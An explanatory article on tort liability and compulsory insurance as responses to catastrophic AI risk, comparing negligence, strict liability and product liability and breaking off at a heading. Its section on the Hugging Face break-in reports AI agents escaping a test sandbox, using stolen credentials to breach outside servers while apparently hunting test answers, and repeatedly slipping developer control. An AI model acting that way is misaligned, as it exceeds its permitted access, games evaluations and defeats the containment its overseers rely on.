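# Developer liability and compulsory insurance as responses to catastrophic AI risk

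## The problem the proposals address and the legal ideas they use

Developer liability is a company's legal responsibility to pay for harm caused by the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it builds. Some researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want legislatures and courts to strengthen that responsibility and require developers to insure against it. Their proposals apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. In January 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, published *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal that most of the others respond to.

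The core claim is that a developer gains from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk, so the developer takes too little care. When a company sells access to a model, the price reflects what the company and its customer stand to gain or lose, but not the risk to everyone else, such as the people who would fall ill if the model helped a terrorist group build a biological weapon. Economists call this an externality because the risk falls on people outside the transaction that created it.

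In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil gave the example of a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The bet is worth $50 billion on average to the company, less a tiny chance of losing everything it has. For the world, a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths is 8,000 expected deaths. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that rate the expected loss is $80 billion, not counting future generations, so the world should refuse a bet that the company should take.

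### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. A surgeon who amputates the wrong leg commits one. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, though legislatures can change it by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists its purposes as compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring harmful conduct and punishing that conduct. The AI proposals rely mostly on deterrence.

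The general rule is negligence, under which people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If a driver hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone, the pedestrian must show that the driver owed a duty of care, that looking at the phone breached it, and that the breach caused a real injury. A driver who took reasonable care is not liable, however bad the injury.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and stay highly risky even when people do them carefully. Blasting is one example. If rubble from a blast hits a passer-by, the contractor pays, however well the crew set the charge. Whether training a frontier model belongs in the same class is disputed.

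Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. If a new toaster catches fire because of bad wiring, the owner can recover from the seller by proving that the toaster was defective when sold and that the defect caused the fire, without proving that anyone was careless. Lawyers often call this strict liability too, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe it as a mix of standards, some of them closer to negligence. For example, a plaintiff who alleges a design defect often has to point to a feasible safer design, which comes close to asking whether the maker took care. It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product. Courts have mostly said that software is not, unless it comes inside a physical object.

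A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, money meant to make up for the harm. A driver who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a parked car owes $3,000. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish or deter, and current law generally requires malice or recklessness before a court can award them. If the driver had rammed the car on purpose, a jury might have added punitive damages. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects that plaintiffs could prove neither malice nor recklessness in most cases of AI harm.

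### Why ordinary damages fail for a catastrophe

Compensatory damages can deter well as long as the company can pay them. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This no longer holds once the harm exceeds what the company owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000 because $30,000 is all they can lose. Such a person is judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay the damages a court would award and so are not fully deterred by them.

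Shavell's model shows where the incentive goes wrong. Let x be the cost of the care a company takes, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the loss if the accident happens, and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society is the x that minimises

x + p(x)L.

Under strict liability, a company that cares only about average profit and loss minimises

x + p(x)y

instead, since y is the most it can lose. If y is smaller than L, the company takes too little care, and if y is small enough it takes none. The same substitution distorts the earlier decision whether to engage in the activity at all. The company goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)y, although it should do so only when the benefit exceeds x + p(x)L.

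Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would do $50 billion of harm, the expected harm and the developer's expected penalty are both 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million. If the disaster would do $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm rises to $50 billion, but the expected penalty is still $500 million because no court can collect more than the company has.

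Suppose that a further round of safety work, costing $400 million, would halve the chance of the $5 trillion disaster. The work would prevent $25 billion of harm on average but save the developer only $250 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it. Work that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $500 billion without making the disaster less likely would save the developer nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. Past the point of bankruptcy, as Weil puts it in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the company has "no further reason to care" about how much worse the harm gets. A richer company has more to lose and so has reason to prevent larger harms, but only up to the value of its assets.

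Shavell showed that the shortfall in care is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, which is awkward for advocates of strict liability. Suppose that courts would regard the $400 million of safety work as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the work only makes a payout less likely, which is worth $250 million to the developer. Under negligence, it removes liability altogether, which is worth the full $500 million, so the developer does the work. This advantage depends on courts being able to determine what reasonable care was. Negligence also does not address the decision to engage in the activity, because a developer that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining risk.

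Insurance also raises the amount of compensation that can be paid, but only up to a limit. Weil told AXRP that current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the pooled cover of the whole US nuclear power industry at about $13 billion, on top of some $500 million from ordinary insurers. At the same value per life, a disaster that killed a million people would come to $10 trillion. Weil calls this kind of risk uninsurable, meaning that the harm would be so large that no insurer or company could pay for it afterwards and no working court could enforce payment.

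Liability could also fail for reasons other than a lack of money. A catastrophe might leave a country without functioning courts, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that even where the courts survive and the defendant is solvent, judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair or bad for society.

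Lawmakers also can't count on developers to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. In the model, an injurer who is indifferent to risk and owns less than the possible harm buys no cover. A legislature could instead require anyone who engages in the activity to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) finds that such a requirement discourages people from engaging in the activity too often. But it also shuts out those who could easily pay the expected loss and would fall short only if the accident happened. The earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is only about $100,000.

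### The package and its authors

Weil proposes strict liability, punitive damages designed for uninsurable risks, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the notice of a talk Weil gave at Harvard, lists all three.

Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove what reasonable care in building a frontier model would have been. Punitive damages would follow a warning shot, a harmful event that is small enough to compensate but reveals the risk of a far larger one. No court could collect damages for the catastrophe itself, so the developer would pay for having risked it when the smaller event occurs. The insurance requirement would take effect even earlier, because a developer could not deploy a model until it found an insurer willing to cover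 it at a price the developer could afford. Weil relies on this requirement to deal with developers who do not believe in the danger. Damages that a company never expects to pay will not change what it does, but an insurer with its own money at stake may be more cautious.

The 2024 paper also makes smaller proposals, such as sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund and announcing the new rules by statute before the first case arises. Weil has since retitled the paper. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites it as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

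Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, presented two shorter papers at a workshop in Vienna in 2024. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) covers catastrophes that insurers could still cover. It proposes making frontier developers alone strictly liable for these, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance, on the model of the US nuclear industry. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) covers harms that no insurer could cover. Trout agrees with Weil that these create an "extreme judgment-proof problem", but doubts that punitive damages would solve it and instead proposes a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers risk-based fees. Trout has since moved closer to the insurance business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists a contact address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the paper.

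Weil's package reflects a view that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is primarily a technical problem but also a policy problem. Aligned systems take more money and time to build, which people in the field call an alignment tax. Weil described liability to AXRP as a "misalignment tax", a charge on systems that pursue something else, and hoped it would be larger than the alignment tax. Weil concedes that a developer with perfect incentives might still release a system that looked safe on everything anyone could know but was not, and thinks no policy short of an outright ban would prevent that.

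### Liability compared with rules set in advance

Many other proposals for governing AI would have a government agency decide what developers must do and penalise those that don't comply, even if no harm results. Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause but lets them choose their own precautions, so officials don't have to know which precautions are best. A developer that expects to pay might run more tests, add safeguards, or hold a model back for six months until researchers have better tools for examining its inner workings.

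Weil puts liability at the centre mainly because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe, and the people most likely to find out work for the developers. Rules are good at making companies adopt established practices but much worse at making them look for new ones, and a company that has complied with every rule pays nothing for the risk that remains. Regulators must also estimate a system's danger before release, whereas a jury does so after the system has failed and can use how it failed as evidence. Like liability, a tax on risky AI would leave the choice of precautions to the company, but it needs a unit to charge for. A carbon tax can charge by the ton because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whoever emits it, while two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

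Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, offers a more general way to choose between liability and regulation, based on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. For frontier AI, the first factor favours liability, since developers know the most. Inability to pay favours regulation, at least for catastrophes, and so does the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank details are stolen with the help of an AI system and who may never learn that AI was involved. They conclude that tort law has an important but subsidiary role, and that lawmakers forced to pick one should probably pick regulation. Weil proposes punitive damages to overcome the inability to pay, but this can work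 only if warning shots are much more common than catastrophes.

Ramakrishnan challenges what looks like the strongest argument for liability. Weil wants liability to put developers' knowledge of the dangers to use, but liability on its own could reduce that knowledge. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate the dangers of its models or publish what it finds, and society depends heavily on developers to discover those dangers. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to make sure that developers are looking for them. This is a serious objection to relying on liability alone, but it has less force against using liability alongside regulation.

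*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) makes a formal case for combining the two. In its model, regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little, and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or lack the money to pay, so it is generally better to use both. Weil also leaves room for a combination. Instead of granting or refusing a licence, a regulator could estimate the worst harm that an AI model might do and set the required amount of insurance accordingly. The developer could then release the model if it found coverage it could afford.

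## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

A legislature that wants developers to pay for the harm they cause has to decide whether victims must prove carelessness. Since negligence is the general rule in US courts, the argument for strict liability depends on which harms negligence would not cover.

### What negligence law already covers

A victim of AI harm who sues in negligence must establish duty, breach, causation and damage, and duty is usually the easiest. People owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, with or without a contract, so a developer owes it to strangers who have never used its model.

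RAND's 2024 primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers both harm that models inflict themselves and harm that people use models to inflict. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the second, a company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think a developer could plausibly be liable for negligence in either case. When they wrote in 2024, courts had decided few if any cases about general-purpose models, but Ramakrishnan reports that the first large batch of suits has since reached the courts.

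Breach is harder to prove. The plaintiff usually has to name a precaution the developer should have taken but did not. If the developer broke a safety statute meant to protect people like the plaintiff, courts treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of breach, and they give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry standards. In the bank example, there may be no such statute or standard, and perhaps nobody knows which change in training would have stopped the hacking. The developer also holds most of the evidence of what it knew, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque. Juries would depend on expert witnesses, but many of the leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies they would testify about.

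The plaintiff must then show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. This gets complicated when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product, and more so when a criminal directly caused the harm. Most courts now hold that a third party's misuse relieves the defendant of liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have warned publicly about misuse of their models, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse that anyone could foresee. States may disagree about AI developers' liability, as they do about gun manufacturers'.

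The last element, damage, excludes some harms. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and damage to property, so nobody could sue over an election swung by fake videos. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the developer's duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

Ramakrishnan also proposes a way around the problem of the missing precaution, which is to import the malfunction doctrine from product liability into negligence. That doctrine lets a plaintiff rely on the way a product failed instead of identifying the flaw. If a model did something that closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. In the bank example, the hacking itself would be enough to reach a jury, although the jury could still find that the developer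 had been careful.

Such changes may come slowly if judges have to make them. A tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, which leaves judges few chances to make new law. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, writes summaries of the law that courts often follow. In October 2024 it approved a project to draw principles for AI from existing tort doctrine. Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement to it afterwards.

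### The decision that negligence leaves out

Weil thinks negligence has a deeper fault that better evidence and faster courts would not fix. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done just as well, even though both choices affected the danger to the pedestrian.

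Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way. They would check whether the company had used established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build or release such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. In Weil's example, OpenAI does all the standard safety training and testing before releasing a model, but someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

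The two standards can lead a developer to different decisions. Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million by releasing a model that might cause a $10 billion disaster, and could pay for the damage. Standard precautions cost $20 million and cut the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 5 percent. Waiting six months for better safety tools would cost another $100 million in lost sales and cut the chance to 0.5 percent. Nobody in the industry waits, so a court would not consider waiting part of reasonable care.

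Under negligence, the standard precautions free the developer from liability, so it takes them and releases the model at once for a profit of $280 million. Under strict liability, it must also count the remaining expected harm, which is $500 million (5 percent of $10 billion) if it releases now and $50 million if it waits.

| Decision | Developer's expected profit under negligence | Developer's expected profit under strict liability |
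|---|---|---|
| Release now | $280 million | –$220 million |
| Release after six months | $180 million | $130 million |
| Never release | $0 | $0 |

The developer releases immediately under negligence and waits under strict liability. If the $300 million is the model's full value to society, the figures in the last column are also the net benefit to society, so waiting is the right decision.

The six-month wait represents any precaution that is not yet standard. Weil argues that only strict liability gives developers a reason to look for such precautions, since reasonable care requires only the established ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that negligence can push a company beyond what regulations require, because courts also consider industry standards, though these standards reflect what companies already do.

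Strict liability could also make trials simpler, since the jury would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in training a frontier model. It could weaken one reason for developers to avoid recording the dangers they find. In a negligence case, a memo showing that engineers knew of a danger may decide the outcome, whereas under strict liability the developer owes compensation with or without the memo.

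These advantages depend on the developer's finances and judgement. If the developer in the example had only $1 billion to lose, it would count the risk of releasing now as $50 million instead of $500 million. Releasing now would then bring $230 million and waiting $175 million, so it would release at once even under strict liability. The developer must also know that the chance of disaster is 5 percent. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release a model may be the ones that most underestimate its danger. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimates the prize. Weil would address both problems through punitive damages and compulsory insurance rather than through the liability standard.

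Courts might also look further than Weil expects, since there is little case law to go on, and legislatures could widen the inquiry by statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a duty to deliberate properly about the risks before developing or releasing a model. But a company that did so and released the model anyway would have met that duty. A statute could go further and have juries decide whether the release itself was reasonable. Juries would then have to weigh the model's whole value against all its dangers, which is harder than the question about precautions that strict liability is meant to spare them.

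### Whether frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity

Judges could impose strict liability without a new statute by extending the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to frontier AI. Many judges apply six factors from the second Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. They consider whether the activity carries a high risk of harm, whether the harm is likely to be great, whether reasonable care would fail to eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. No single factor is decisive. The third Restatement has a shorter test, under which an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

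The evidence on the first two factors has changed quickly. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that frontier development might qualify if AI systems became able to launch cyberattacks on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Some critics who share Weil's fear of catastrophe doubt that AI should be classed as abnormally dangerous, as blasting is. Blasting and wild animals had already hurt people when courts put them in that class, and nobody disputes that they are dangerous. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether one will. Weil replies that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures are weak evidence of the size of the risk,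 but they would make it awkward for the companies to argue in court that it was unforeseeable. A court would not need to accept the risk of extinction, because an ordinary risk of serious physical harm is enough, such as the risk from cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids.

Whether reasonable care can remove the danger may depend on what the company is doing. Nobody has a reliable way to make a highly capable model safe, which favours strict liability for deploying one. But during training and testing, the developer can keep the model on computers with no connection to the outside world. If good isolation works, testing is dangerous only when the developer isolates the model badly, and a negligence rule can deal with that.

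How common the activity is depends on how the court describes it, since only a few companies train and release frontier models, but using AI is now part of everyday life. The suitability of the place matters little for software because an agent with internet access can reach connected computers anywhere, whereas a contractor can blast safely in a desert but not in a city. Value to the community counts against strict liability under the second Restatement, and Weil agrees that AI could speed up economic growth and help cure major diseases. The third Restatement omits this factor.

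Courts are also reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually do not apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object once the maker no longer controls it. A contractor who sets off dynamite is strictly liable, for example, but the company that sold it is not. A developer arguably keeps control of a model that it runs on its own servers and sells access to, but it gives up control if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Developers could therefore face less liability under the rule for open release, even though they can no longer withdraw or repair a model once they have published it.

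There is a good argument that deploying frontier AI is abnormally dangerous under the shorter test and a weaker one under the longer, six-factor test, but a cautious judge could reject both. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that courts could apply the doctrine if they were persuaded of the dangers, or that state legislatures could instruct them to apply strict liability to specified AI harms. A legislature that did so would not have to satisfy the six factors.

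### Objections to strict liability

The critics who reject the comparison with blasting also think strict liability is unfair, because no developer can guarantee how its model will behave when other people use it, and a developer that took every possible precaution could still have to pay. They add that courts have set workable standards of care in cases with difficult engineering and medical evidence. They would keep negligence but reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

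Reversing the burden of proof would help victims, because the company holds most of the evidence. But courts still would not examine the decision to release the model, and someone with a $75,000 injury still could not afford to answer the developer's expert witnesses. On fairness, if a careful developer does not pay, the loss falls on a victim who may have been just as careful and had no share in the profits.

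Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks that the United States has already tried to make companies safer through expansive liability, and that it was "a failure". *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how mid-twentieth-century judges and scholars, including Roger Traynor, Guido Calabresi and William Prosser, widened negligence and applied strict liability to products. They expected companies to buy insurance and compete to make safer goods. Instead, Ball argues, the insurance system nearly broke down. Medical malpractice premiums rose by 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers left the US market, and towns that could not get insurance cut public services and removed diving boards from their swimming pools.

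Ball also objects that strict liability leaves juries to decide what caused an injury, often against expert opinion. In one case, a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed a weedkiller for his cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency rates the chemical as an unlikely carcinogen. Appeals reduced the award to $21 million. The objection applies directly to AI, because strict liability would remove the dispute over reasonable care from a trial but not the dispute over whether the model caused the harm.

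The rest of the history is weaker evidence against Weil. Malpractice is a form of negligence, so the rise in doctors' premiums does not count against strict liability in particular. Ball accepts that nobody can say how many lives the expansion of liability saved, so its benefits cannot be weighed against its harms. Ball's main objection in principle is that courts overrode contracts in which buyers and sellers had agreed who would bear a risk, but the people Weil most wants to protect have no contract with the developer. Weil argues that these strangers lack the leverage of a dissatisfied customer, who can at least move to a competitor.

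Strict liability could also stop developers from releasing models that would do more good than harm. Weil replies that it discourages a release only when the expected liability approaches the benefits, and that society should want caution then. This is true if the developer and its customers receive all the benefits. Suppose instead that the model in the earlier example would bring another $600 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for it, such as patients helped by research done with it, and that no better safety tools are on the way. Releasing it would now be worth $380 million to society. The developer would release it under negligence but not under strict liability, where it would still expect to lose $220 million. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it is more sensitive to such benefits.

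Weil would have the government pay for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, as Congress already does with billions of dollars of tax money a year. In the example, any grant above $220 million would make the release worthwhile again. Letting developers put strangers at risk is also a subsidy, but a badly targeted one, because it helps the companies that create the most risk the most. Weil's remedy requires both strict liability and public funding, and a judge who adopts the first cannot create the second. It therefore works better for a legislature than for a court.

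Liability also gives developers little incentive to fund safety research that all of them could use. Weil (2024) explains in *The limits of liability* that this research is a public good, because one company can use an idea without leaving less for others, and the idea is hard to keep secret. Suppose a new safety technique would cost $600 million to develop and save each of five developers $200 million in expected damages. It is worth $1 billion to them together, but none will pay for it alone. Weil would fund such research through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy.

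Liability also cannot address some of the ways one company makes another more dangerous. If Meta publishes an advanced model and Chinese competitors learn enough from it to catch up, OpenAI may rush out a product that hurts someone. Weil accepts that nobody could hold Meta liable for that harm, and that open release may need direct regulation. The disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues is therefore narrower than the labels "centrepiece" and "gap-filler" suggest. Both sides would combine liability with regulation, and they differ mainly over whether regulators or developers are better placed to find the right precautions.

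### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident began while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. Agents running on those models got out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state says that about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

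Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had used a similar story to illustrate negligence. In their version, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and spreads worldwide.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have little trouble proving duty or causation. A company that tests hacking tools owes care to the owners of other computers, and no outside criminal intervened. To show breach, Hugging Face could draw on California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only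 when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI has since tightened its internet restrictions and added monitoring, which suggests that it could have done more. But California's rules of evidence do not let a plaintiff use later fixes to prove negligence, so Hugging Face would need other evidence that these measures were feasible in July. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. That would help OpenAI in a negligence case, because a company that does what the rest of its industry does looks less careless, but it would not be a complete defence.

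The type of damage could be a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face could claim the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, but a court might regard that as purely economic loss, which negligence often does not cover. Ramakrishnan's proposed extension would help, because hacking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it.

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove that the sandbox was badly built. But unless a statute imposed strict liability, it would have to persuade a court that testing such models is abnormally dangerous, partly by showing that reasonable care cannot remove the danger. Proof that a better sandbox would have held would help a negligence claim but weaken that argument. Evidence that every major lab has the same problem would have the opposite effect, because it would make OpenAI seem less careless but its activity more dangerous.

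Under negligence, a developer planning its next test would need to work out how secure a sandbox has to be to satisfy a court. Strict liability would also give it a reason to consider whether to run hundreds of agents without the usual safeguards at all. But cleaning up one break-in costs little for a company of OpenAI's size, so neither standard would change its behavior much unless it also had to pay something for the larger harm the agents could have done.

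California is suing on different grounds. Bonta filed the case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Unlike a negligence plaintiff, the state therefore does not have to show that it suffered a loss of its own.

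The Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. The complaint describes other incidents, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

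Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and, he says, received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including a detailed technical report and a separate independent one (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also says the suit appears to single it out.

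The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 between them, but they could owe far more if it counted each misled customer instead. The state also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. Those orders would probably matter more to the company than the penalties, and would work much like regulation.

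Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is closer to an ordinary tort case. Its ten counts include two of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, but it concerns ChatGPT's dangers to its users. A win for California would not settle whether a developer owes damages for harm done by a model it tested carefully. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta was still introducing the case in his weekly newsletter on November 22. No court appears to have ruled on any of the claims by early December.

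## Defining the event that makes a developer liable

Even under strict liability, a developer does not pay for every loss its model helps to cause. If a model's good advice helps a shopkeeper draw customers away from the shop across the road, nobody owes that shop compensation. A statute therefore has to define the event that makes the developer liable. In a US Senate bill and the European Union's new product liability rules, that event is a defect in the product, while bills in Rhode Island define it as conduct by the AI system that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it.

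### Whether a model is a product

US courts have barely begun to decide whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to AI characters. A 14-year-old boy had taken his own life after one of the characters encouraged him to "come home". According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), the court treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. The lawyers Berbari and Laws explain that the plaintiff could bring product liability claims over the app's failure to check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but not over the characters' remarks. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can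 Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

The distinction between design and expression could be hard to apply when the defendant's product is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. If an agent swindles people by email, its developer might argue that the emails are expression.

OpenAI makes a broader argument in a group of California cases over ChatGPT, where its filings describe the chatbot as a "software based service". Product liability does not usually cover services, so National Law Review expects this argument to be decisive if a court accepts it. A legislature can settle the question by declaring that AI systems are products, but the industry opposes that too. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called such a declaration the "core error" of an Illinois bill on chatbots.

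### Proving a defect in a trained model

Product liability law recognises three main kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a loose wire in one toaster out of thousands, and a plaintiff shows it by comparing the product with the design. This rarely helps against a trained model, because every copy is the same. A plaintiff might argue that a model trained to be honest departs from its design when it commits fraud, but would have no blueprint to compare the model's weights with, because the training process produces them and no engineer specifies them.

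A design defect is a flaw that every unit shares, so the plaintiff often needs a safer design for comparison. An engineer can build a safer ladder and show it to the jury, but no ordinary plaintiff can retrain a model that cost more than $100 million. Experts also can't reliably predict how different training would have changed one behaviour, or what new faults it would have introduced. The plaintiff can more easily point to controls around the model, such as a second model that screens outgoing emails, or a rule that a person must approve each payment, but must still show that the control would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

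A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a risk that it knew or should have known about. The best evidence against an AI developer would be internal test results that revealed the risk before release. But a warning only helps people who read it and can act on it. The strangers whom a model might harm never see the warning, and a terrorist might learn from it that the model can help with a weapon.

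### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) on September 29, 2025 (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. It covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whatever its size. Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system counts as a developer.

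A plaintiff could win by proving careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is a form of strict liability, so the developer would pay even if it had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the victim.

To prove careless design, a plaintiff would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. A jury could also infer a defect from the accident itself, if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind and other causes do not fully explain this one. This inference resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan would bring into negligence law. The bill defines design to include the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and "unexpected skills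 or behaviors", so a developer could not argue in its defense that nobody designed the model to commit fraud.

The plaintiff would not need to show an alternative design if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". This exception is the closest the bill comes to addressing whether the company should have released the model at all, a question Weil thinks negligence leaves out. But a court would probably apply it only to products with great dangers and little value, and a general-purpose model has too many legitimate uses to qualify easily.

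The strict liability ground is unclear because the bill does not define a "defective condition". The alternative-design test and the inference from the accident both belong to the careless-design ground. A court could use a test of its own, such as whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It could instead borrow the alternative-design test, but then strict liability would add little to negligence.

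### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

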